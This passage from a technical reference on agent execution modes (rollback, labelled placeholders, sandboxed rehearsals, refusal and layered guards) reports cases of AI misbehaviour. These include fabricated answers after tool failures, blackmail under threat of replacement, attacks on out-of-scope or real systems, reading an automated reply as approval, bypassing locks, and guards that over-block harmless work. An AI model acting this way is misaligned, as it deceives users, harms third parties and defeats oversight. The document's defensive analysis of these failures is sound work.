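Comparing values also misses dependencies between changes. Gyawali and colleagues give the example of a software package that needs another package installed before it. Removing the earlier package would break the later one, even if nobody had changed the earlier package's files. Tracing these dependencies requires a record of what each program has read, as well as what it has written.

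The outage agent's configuration edit has a delayed consequence of this kind. If the service runs for a day with the 30-day limit, it may discard two months of data. Restoring the old configuration file resets the limit to 90 days but doesn't bring back the data.

### Repeating a payment after a restore

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent has learned from what it has changed in the world. A restore can leave the two inconsistent. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that removes malware from code, scans it and records that it is clean. If a rollback restores the infected files but keeps the scan result, the agent may release the infected code as safe.

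The opposite mismatch can make an agent repeat an action. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends $500 to Bob with a unique payment reference, and the bank transfers the money. The agent then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, whose faulty reply crashes the agent. The software restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the payment, so it has no record of paying Bob and pays him again.

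The reference works as an idempotency key only if a retry repeats it exactly. An ordinary program would repeat it, but a language model may write a new one each time, because models can produce different text on different runs even at their most predictable setting. If it does, the bank treats the second request as a new payment, and Bob receives $1,000.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on a simulated bank, using Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B. Duplicate payments occurred in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without a restore. They also examined problems reported in 12 agent frameworks and found that none guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. A duplicate is less likely if the surrounding software creates the reference and stores it outside the checkpoint, but the software still has to detect that the new request is a repeat.

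Restoring an agent can also let it reuse an approval. In another of their tests, a manager gives an agent a single-use code to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, an employee restores the agent to the point just after it received the code, then tells it to delete a different customer's data. Both attempts worked when the server checked only that the code was genuine, but failed when it kept a list of used codes. Tying the code to one exact deletion, as Kodathala and colleagues propose for approvals, should also prevent this.

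ACRFence, the defence that Zheng and colleagues propose, keeps a log of irreversible actions outside the checkpoint. After a restore, a language model compares each new request with the log. If the request has the same meaning as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the recorded reply without running the action again. If an important detail has changed, such as the recipient, it blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. It also warns an agent that is about to reuse a spent credential. The researchers have not built or tested ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or that an attacker could manipulate it.

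Erasing all of an agent's memory of a failed attempt would waste what it learned. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's context and files together but keeps notes on earlier attempts. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns that such notes can become outdated. If the outage agent's deletion is reversed, a note that the date range was wrong remains useful, but a note that the disk has free space becomes false.

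### What the outage agent can do first

The agent can read the logs immediately, as long as a filter masks the key. If the key is exposed, restoring an earlier context could remove it from the agent's later input but could not take it back from anyone who had already received it.

The configuration edit can also run first if the software saves the old file and restores it only when nobody else has edited the file since. Someone should check the new limit before the service restarts, because the service may start discarding data once it does.

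The deletion should wait for the engineer unless the software has copied the 40,000 records, and any linked records the deletion would remove, to another disk and confirmed that the copy works. With that copy, the agent can delete the originals and free the disk immediately. A later restore must not overwrite newer records, and it cannot reverse decisions people made while the originals were missing.

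Restarting the service is hard to classify. Nobody can undo a restart, and Waghmare and Sufi's R3 includes effects on service availability, so their guard would require approval. But the service is already down, so a failed restart would probably do little further harm. The agent can reasonably try it once the disk has space and someone has checked the configuration.

The message to the operations team has to wait until the result of the restart is known and the message has been checked for secrets. A second message can correct a false report that the service is working, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a key. The software should also record outside the checkpoint that the message was sent, or a restored agent may send it again.

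## What the agent is told about a simulated, held or shortened result

When a system holds or simulates a call, the agent receives a placeholder result, and the developer has to decide whether to label it as one. Suppose the outage agent's deletion is waiting for the engineer's approval. An unlabelled placeholder imitates a real result, such as "40,000 rows deleted", while a labelled one, such as Atomix's "queued", shows that the deletion hasn't happened. Developers face the same choice with redacted and shortened results, where the software can mark the gap or leave the agent to notice it.

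An unlabelled placeholder keeps the agent working as usual. That suits a test bench such as ToolEmu, where developers want to see what the agent would do next and nobody relies on its report. In live work, the agent acts on the false result and repeats it to people. The outage agent tries to restart the ordering service, but the restart fails because the disk is still full. Its context records a successful deletion, so it looks for another cause and may change network settings that were not at fault. It then tells the operations team that it has removed the old records. An agent that receives "email sent" for a held email will tell its user that the email has gone. If a reviewer later rejects the email, the user may never find out.

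With a labelled placeholder, the agent can accurately report that the deletion is waiting and the service is still down. But the label may also lead it to submit the deletion again, putting a second copy in the queue, or to stop work it could have continued. It could also free disk space by deleting something else that needs no approval, which would be worse than waiting.

### Whether agents notice a bad result

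Most experiments on this question use failed calls rather than held ones. The agent is in a similar position in both cases, because it has asked for something and not received it.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, made every tool call fail and examined how a model reported the failure. Each question asked for a value that only the tool could supply, such as an account balance. Some calls returned an error, while others returned the status "ok" but nothing usable. The researchers counted an answer as dishonest if the model stated a value that the result could not support, or declined to answer and gave a false reason. The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a prompt telling it to base its answer on the value the tool returned. The table shows the results for 86 questions of each kind.

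| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A server error | Error | 0.0 |
| A timeout | Error | 0.0 |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | OK | 45.3 |
| An unreadable value | OK | 23.3 |
| Outdated information | OK | 18.6 |
| A reply without the necessary field | OK | 14.0 |
| No data | OK | 8.1 |
| Text cut off before the value | OK | 3.5 |

The model was dishonest in 14.1% of all its answers, but never after an announced error. The redaction figure is the most worrying for sanitised execution, though it probably overstates the harm. The published rates combine invented values with answers that repeat the mask, such as "the balance is [REDACTED]", which few users would mistake for a balance.

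Shortened results can be much more dangerous than the last row suggests. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents multi-step tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and made one tool call in each run go wrong. In one experiment, they kept the task and the faulty call the same and varied only what the call returned.

| What the faulty call returned | Correct answer (%) | Invented or unsupported answer (%) | Failure reported, or no answer (%) |
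|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data that looked plausible | 42.0 | 35.2 | 22.8 |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6 | 19.8 | 24.7 |
| A statement that the data were unavailable | 60.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

The agents did best when they were told openly that the data were unavailable, partly because each task had another way to get the answer. When they received partial data, they often didn't look for another way. In one example, an agent received half of the rows, added them up and reported revenue of 32,000, when the correct total was 48,750.

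The two studies got different results for truncation because they cut different things. Sethi and colleagues removed the requested value, so its absence was obvious. Kaynar and colleagues left enough rows to calculate an answer, but it was wrong. A record limit in the outage could also lead to a wrong answer. If the order table returns 100 of the 40,000 old records without a notice that the rest are missing, an agent estimating how much space the deletion would free may well use only those 100.

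Agents rarely checked partial or malformed data. In 91% of runs where a call returned it, they repeated the call at most once. Kaynar and colleagues also tried a prompt telling agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Across all faults, the prompt reduced invented answers from 17.3% to 13.7%, but for truncated data the rate went from 38% to 40%, possibly because agents didn't notice that anything was missing.

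A second, stronger model that monitored the agent by checking its answers against the tool results did better overall, reducing invented answers to 10.8%, but the rate was still 32.1% when the data was truncated. The monitor checked for values that the tools had not returned, so it could miss a total calculated from half the rows, which is consistent with the data the agent received.

### Labels that survive until the final report

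An enforcing layer can do better than either the agent or a monitor because it redacted, cut or held the result itself, so it doesn't have to infer that something is missing. Sethi and colleagues suggest that software at the tool boundary should report failures that would otherwise be silent, although they have not tested this.

The label also has to reach the agent intact. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) calls for ways to carry a tool's limitations through the intermediate software and the agent, so they stay visible in the final output. In the outage, a small script might call the database tool and print "done" whenever the call returns without an error. The agent would then read "done" even though the database layer had returned "queued".

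Another approach is to require the agent to classify each result before it answers. Sethi and colleagues told the model to begin with a status line, OK or FAILED, and to choose FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. Dishonest answers fell from 97 out of 688 (14.1%) to 6. An instruction to verify the result, without a named status for failure, reduced the rate only to 6.5%. The researchers conclude that the model needs an explicit alternative to answering. None of the nine agent frameworks whose prompts they examined specified what a model should do when a tool fails.

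However, every tool call in the benchmark failed, so the test could not show how often the status line would make an agent reject a good result. A held call would need a third status, such as PENDING, because it has neither succeeded nor failed.

### What agents do after an honest label

The effect of a label depends on how the agent receives it. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) studied 13 open models that had to decide whether to repeat a failed call, correct it or stop. The right response to a temporary error in these tests was to repeat the call. When the error appeared in the ordinary tool result, five of six mid-sized models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of them never did.

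The researchers then repeated the error in a new message and added a sentence of guidance, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." On a benchmark called ToolMaze, this raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones. It made no measurable difference on another benchmark, which included silent corruption of data. No single format worked best for every model.

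For the held deletion, these results suggest using a placeholder that includes the next step, such as: "This deletion is waiting for the engineer's approval. The records still exist. Do not submit it again, and continue only with work that does not depend on it." This recommendation is an extrapolation, because the studies by Woo, Kaynar and Sethi and their colleagues all tested failures, and an agent may respond differently to a delay.

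A label should also explain why the call did not run, since an agent may treat a deliberate restriction as a fault to repair. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing the permissions on locked files. When they removed this restriction in 24 tasks, the model DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. They count this as successful recovery, which is right if someone locked the file by mistake, but not if the lock was a safeguard that the agent bypassed.

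*AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should decline to act, scores some workarounds differently. If an essential tool fails and no alternative exists, the agent should report the failure, and it gets no credit for abstaining if it uses other tools and presents the result as complete. In the outage, the agent can identify the kind of obstacle it has met from "waiting for the engineer's approval" but not from "permission denied".

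### Whether a simulation predicts real behaviour

A developer may want to rehearse the whole outage repair on a copy of the system before trusting the agent with the real one. The rehearsal is informative only if the agent would behave much the same way when its actions have real effects.

*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) reports an experiment set in a fictional company. A model with access to email came across an executive's plan to replace it and information it could use to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test.

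The difference is large, but it is only a correlation, because Anthropic sorted the runs by what the model stated and did not control what it believed. If the story seemed contrived in some runs, that could have caused both the model's remark about a test and its milder behaviour. A model already heading towards blackmail might also have called the scenario real to justify its choice. To show that the belief caused the difference, researchers would have to change the belief and keep everything else the same.

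*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong et al., 2026) tested 12 agents on the same 1,072 simulated scenarios under two prompts. One told the agent that it was trusted to operate independently, and the other stressed that actions outside normal operations were prohibited. The warning reduced unsafe behaviour in most categories of risk. A similar pair of prompts could test whether agents behave differently when the same environment is described as real or simulated, though a model might not believe the description.

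Another approach is to make a test hard to recognise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). It found no confirmed sabotage, and the models could not reliably tell the simulated runs from real deployment data. This makes it less likely that the models behaved well only because they had recognised a test, but doesn't rule it out, because two of them could tell tests from deployment when prompted. Those two also often refused the research tasks, which left fewer chances to observe sabotage.

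Two simulations can also give opposite impressions of the same model. In an OpenAI simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledges, however, that a model's awareness of being evaluated limits what its tests show.

AISI's September 2026 results showed the opposite, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In simulated security tests, Astra completed attacks on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, and the tasks were very different from OpenAI's, so both sets of results can be correct. Neither gives a rate of misbehaviour that a developer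 could apply to another system.

In AISI's test, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A system that holds actions for a person's approval should therefore never return an ambiguous message in that person's place. It would be safer to reply, "No one has answered, so this action is not approved."

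### When the simulation was real

The opposite mistake is to treat a real system as a simulated one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents that occurred while Claude models were attempting security exercises built by an outside partner. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

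Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The systems belonged to three organisations. The models' written reasoning gives some indication of what they believed.

| Model | Runs | Outcome | What its reasoning indicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's production data | Eventually recognised in every run that the system was real, but continued |
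| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Its code ran on 15 real systems, and it gained access to a security company's infrastructure | Noted that the action would be wrong on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | 1 | Gained access to one company's application | Took its targets to be simulated, later concluded that one was real, and stopped |

Mythos 5 concluded that it was in a simulation partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct. It did not reconsider when real systems began to run its code, because it took those systems for scripted parts of the exercise.

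Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were pursuing their assigned task and had been given a false description of their surroundings. That explanation fits the research model best. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. In two of those four runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

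The newest of the three models was the only one to stop, but Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. The prompts set the models' beliefs, at least at first, which the 2025 study did not do. But there were no matching runs with an accurate prompt, so nobody can tell how much the false statement contributed. In a later and larger review, Anthropic counted four incidents, all with the same partner and all with models given the same false information.

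Together, these incidents and the blackmail study suggest that developers cannot correct for an agent's awareness of a simulation by adjusting the results in one direction. In the blackmail scenario, models that mentioned a test behaved better, perhaps because they expected someone to judge their conduct. In the security exercises, a simulation made attacks appear permitted and harmless. An agent rehearsing the outage might handle the copied records with unusual care, or delete them freely because they are only copies.

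In AISI's tests, Astra attacked targets outside its permitted scope, but no live system was affected because those targets were all simulated. In Anthropic's exercises, the prompt described a barrier that did not exist.

AISI has also had an incident outside a simulation, during a security exercise in which it deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the simulated networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds. AISI reports that agents nevertheless took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It could not be certain whether the agent had believed the scenario was fictional.

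In a later AISI test, a misconfiguration gave two models more access inside a simulated company network than the researchers had intended. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's statement that the internet was off in every run. The mistake affected the measurement but could not expose an outside system the way Anthropic's did. In July 2026, however, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw.

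For a rehearsal of the outage repair, the copied system should therefore have no working credentials for the real database and no route to the internet. Someone should test both restrictions before the agent starts. The prompt should list the systems the agent may change and include an instruction to stop if it reaches any other. The agent can still receive labels such as "this deletion affects a copy", if they are true.

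## When refusal is better: the costs compared in a worked example

Every intermediate mode adds something that can go wrong. A dry run can omit an effect, a filter can miss a key, and an agent can mistake a placeholder for a real result. Refusal only requires checking the action against a rule. If software refuses the deletion in the outage, the disk stays full, but the old records remain safe without depending on a forecast, a reviewer or a backup.

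### The case for refusing

Security engineers prefer to decide most refusals in advance by giving a program only the permissions its task requires, which they call least privilege. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies this principle to agents at several levels, such as the tools an agent can see, the arguments it may use and the amount of data it gets back.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) enforces the principle with rules on tool names and arguments, and refuses any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether each change would allow any new call. If so, the change needs approval; otherwise it applies automatically.

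In the outage, the first rules might let the agent only read the ordering service's logs. Once the logs showed a full disk, the model would propose allowing the deletion, and the solver would send that change for approval. If a planted line in the logs led the model to propose allowing the key to be sent to an outside address, that change would need approval too.

On AgentDojo, Progent cut attack success against a GPT-4o agent from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent stayed about as useful as before. In that test, the software approved every new permission automatically. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the proposed changes would have added a permission. A cruder filter let more attacks through and prevented more useful work because it could only block a tool entirely or allow every use of it.

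Withholding a permission from the start also avoids half-finished work. An agent without permission to change the service reads the logs, reports the full disk and stops. If the software instead refuses partway through the task, blocking the deletion after the agent has edited the configuration, the service is left altered and still down.

Some harm also cannot be remedied. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user had asked for. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. A permission limited to the user's own booking would have prevented the removal.

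ASD recommends limiting agents to low-risk tasks, and its guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), favours "reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. The guidance still allows some dangerous actions, such as deleting critical records, if a person approves them.

### What blocked work costs

A narrow permission hinders an agent when the work needs what it forbids. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested one guard under two sets of permissions, using five small or mid-sized Qwen models. The guard checks each call against rules written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and refuses the call if it lacks a fact that a rule requires.

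On customer service tasks, the rules allowed the changes that company policy permitted. Agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the guard and none with it. Task success was 72.7% without the guard and 70.9% with it, not a statistically significant difference.

On a second benchmark, the guard let agents read data but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks, in which the malicious request is in the prompt, fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The guard did not lower the success rate on the telecom tasks, which needed no changes.

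A guard can also refuse work that its own rules should permit. *TACT-Bench* (2026) compares two guards on 1,242 harmless episodes each. Tool-Guard blocked calls in 32 episodes, and none of those calls was authorised. Policy-Guard blocked calls in 307 episodes (24.7%). Of the authorised calls it stopped, 175 went ahead later, after the agent completed a step such as getting explicit confirmation. Another 147 never went ahead, and 100 of the 101 episodes in which they occurred failed.

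Harmless uses of sensitive tools made up 43.6% of one guard's 307 false alarms in *StepGuard* (2026). A second review can recover some wrongly flagged calls. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), a reviewing model released 23 of 73 harmless calls that the first check had flagged. It also released 2 of 68 malicious calls on a separate development set.

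Agents may then make the loss worse by giving up. *AgentGuard* (2026) reports 129 runs in which its guardrails made a coding agent safer, but 55 runs lost harmless work. According to the paper, the main remaining problem is that blocked agents abandon work they could still do.

People seem to rarely want an agent to refuse outright. For *DelegationBench* (2026), three computer science students judged what an agent should do in 156 scenarios. The majority chose acting in 69, asking first in 71 and refusing in one. The benchmark is mainly about permission, so it probably contains few requests that an agent should refuse whatever the user says.

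Software can sometimes scale down a call instead of refusing it. If an account has spent 60 of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70, a search devised by Sankar and colleagues can propose 40 and prove that the rules allow it. The search found a permitted alternative for 88 of 252 calls that the guard had refused because of their arguments. The researchers ran it on recorded refusals, so its effect on live agents is unknown.

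### How users respond to strict rules

Users may switch off a rule that gets in their way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes someone who disabled delete protection in Cursor so that the agent could clear up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The same study found that some sandboxes blocked tests and software builds. Repeated offers to run the blocked commands outside the sandbox then pushed users to disable it.

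Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Some users have also written rules that allow any Python command, which in practice allows almost anything. These figures concern requests for approval, so they show how people respond to interruption more than to refusal. They also don't prove that users are careless, because data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) show that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

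A system can reserve refusal for the effects that no other mode can contain. YoloFS, the file system from the *YOLO* study, stages all file changes until the user commits them. It cannot stage the reading of a secret, so it blocks access to sensitive files unless the user permits it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions. In 11 further tasks with hidden destructive effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three.

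### A model of the choice

The following model is this reference's own, and its figures are invented. An action brings benefit B if it is harmless and causes loss L if it is harmful, which happens with probability p. B measures the gain compared with not acting, so it includes the cost of letting an outage continue. An intermediate mode keeps a share u of the benefit, lets through a share r of the harm and costs c each time. The expected values are:

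full execution = (1 − p)B − pL

intermediate mode = u(1 − p)B − rpL − c

refusal = 0

Suppose B = 10, p = 0.01, u = 0.95, r = 0.1 and c = 2. Full execution is worth 9.9 − 0.01L, and the mode is worth 7.405 − 0.001L. Full execution is best when L is below about 277, the mode is best when L is between about 277 and about 7,405, and refusal is best above that.

| Loss if the action is harmful (L) | Full execution | Intermediate mode | Refusal | Best choice |
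|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.9 | 7.3 | 0 | Full execution |
| 5,000 | −40.1 | 2.4 | 0 | Intermediate mode |
| 50,000 | −490.1 | −42.6 | 0 | Refusal |

In the outage, the first row might be an edit to a configuration file with a saved copy. The second might be a deletion with a recent backup, and the third might be a deletion without one.

*CATWAY* (2026) uses a similar pair of thresholds to decide whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. A middle option is not always worth having, though. In the model above, the mode is the best choice for some value of L only if

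c < (u − r)(1 − p)B.

With these figures, the limit is about 8.4. A mode that keeps little of the benefit has a much lower limit. The read-only agents that Sankar and colleagues tested kept about 24% of their success on harmless tasks and let through about 10% of the direct attacks that had succeeded before. If we use those shares as u and r, the limit falls to about 1.3.

### What the model hides

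The best choice can depend on differences in p that are too small to measure. At L = 5,000, the mode is better than refusal if p is 1%, but worse if p exceeds about 1.5%. If 10 of 1,000 past calls were harmful, the 95% confidence interval for p would be about 0.5% to 1.8%, so either option could be better. An error in r matters as much. If the mode lets through 20% of the harm instead of 10%, refusal becomes better when L exceeds about 3,700.

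An attacker can also change p by choosing the action. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), carefully written injections made agents misuse their privileges in 79% to 91% of attacks on average, depending on the type of agent. At p = 0.8, the mode loses value however small L is, and full execution is worthwhile only if L is below 2.5. Even if an attacker reached only one action in fifty and succeeded 80% of the time, that alone would put p at 1.6%, enough to make refusal the better choice at L = 5,000. The attacker can also raise r by finding actions that the mode misses, as the adaptive attacks on filters did.

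Harm also builds up over many calls. Over 1,000 calls at L = 5,000, the mode gains 7,405 and loses 5,000 on average, leaving 2,405. But there is a 63% chance that at least one harmful action gets through. A company that could not survive such a loss should not rely on the average. The decision rule in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) adds a separate limit on the probability of a large loss. If a company set that limit at 1% for a whole run, it could make only ten calls in this mode.

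The order of the calls also matters. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an irreversible action can remove later options, so handing a decision to a person may help less as side effects accumulate. The engineer can do more good by questioning the date range before the deletion than by reviewing the report afterwards. Losses from separate calls also don't simply add up, as with the key that leaked through a summary.

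Finally, refusal is worth zero only if the agent then stops. An agent that looks for a way round the obstacle, like the one that deleted PocketOS's data, can still do harm.

### Two layers that miss the same things

Combining two modes looks like a way to keep more work out of the refusal range. If the first lets through a share r₁ of the harm and the second a share r₂, together they let through r₁ × r₂, provided that they fail independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives this multiplication rule for any number of layers, along with the same condition. Without independence, the share is

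r₁ × (the share of the first layer's misses that the second also misses).

Suppose the outage agent's deletion goes through a preview and then an approval, and each normally misses 10% of harmful deletions. If these failures were independent, the two checks together would miss only 1%. But the engineer judges the deletion by reading the preview. If the preview omits linked records in other tables, the engineer has no reason to object, so the approval fails whenever the preview does and the two checks together still miss 10%.

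Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often real checks fail together on 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two language models each missed 10.5% of the actions. If they had failed independently, 1.1% would have got past both, but 5.2% did, so each model missed about half of what the other missed. Only 1.3% got past both one of these models and AgentTrust's text-matching rules, close to the 1.4% expected if the two failed independently.

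This suggests that two different kinds of check are better than two of the same kind, but Yang could not establish that the rules and the models were independent. The rules also missed 52.9% of harmful actions in one set of cases they had not been written for, mostly about cloud systems. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rules' misses by a fifth overall, but the new rules caught nothing that three models together had missed.

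The results also depend on whether anyone handles the cases that a check passes to a person. One model sent 47 of the 560 actions for human review. It missed 1.4% of the 560 if those 47 count as stopped and 9.8% if they don't.

Suppose two layers in the cost model each keep 95% of the benefit, cost 2 and let through 10% of the harm. Whether the second layer is worth adding depends heavily on how much their failures overlap.

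| Layers used | Harm let through (%) | Refusal is best when L exceeds about |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 10 | 7,405 |
| Two, with independent failures | 1 | 49,350 |
| Two, where the second misses half of what the first misses | 5 | 9,870 |
| Two, with identical failures | 10 | 4,935 |

If both layers miss the same actions, the second adds cost and lost work but no protection, so refusal becomes the better choice sooner than with one layer. Yang's test actions were fixed, and no attacker adapted to the checks. A real attacker would search for actions that both layers miss, so even layers that seem to fail independently on fixed cases may let through far more than 1%.
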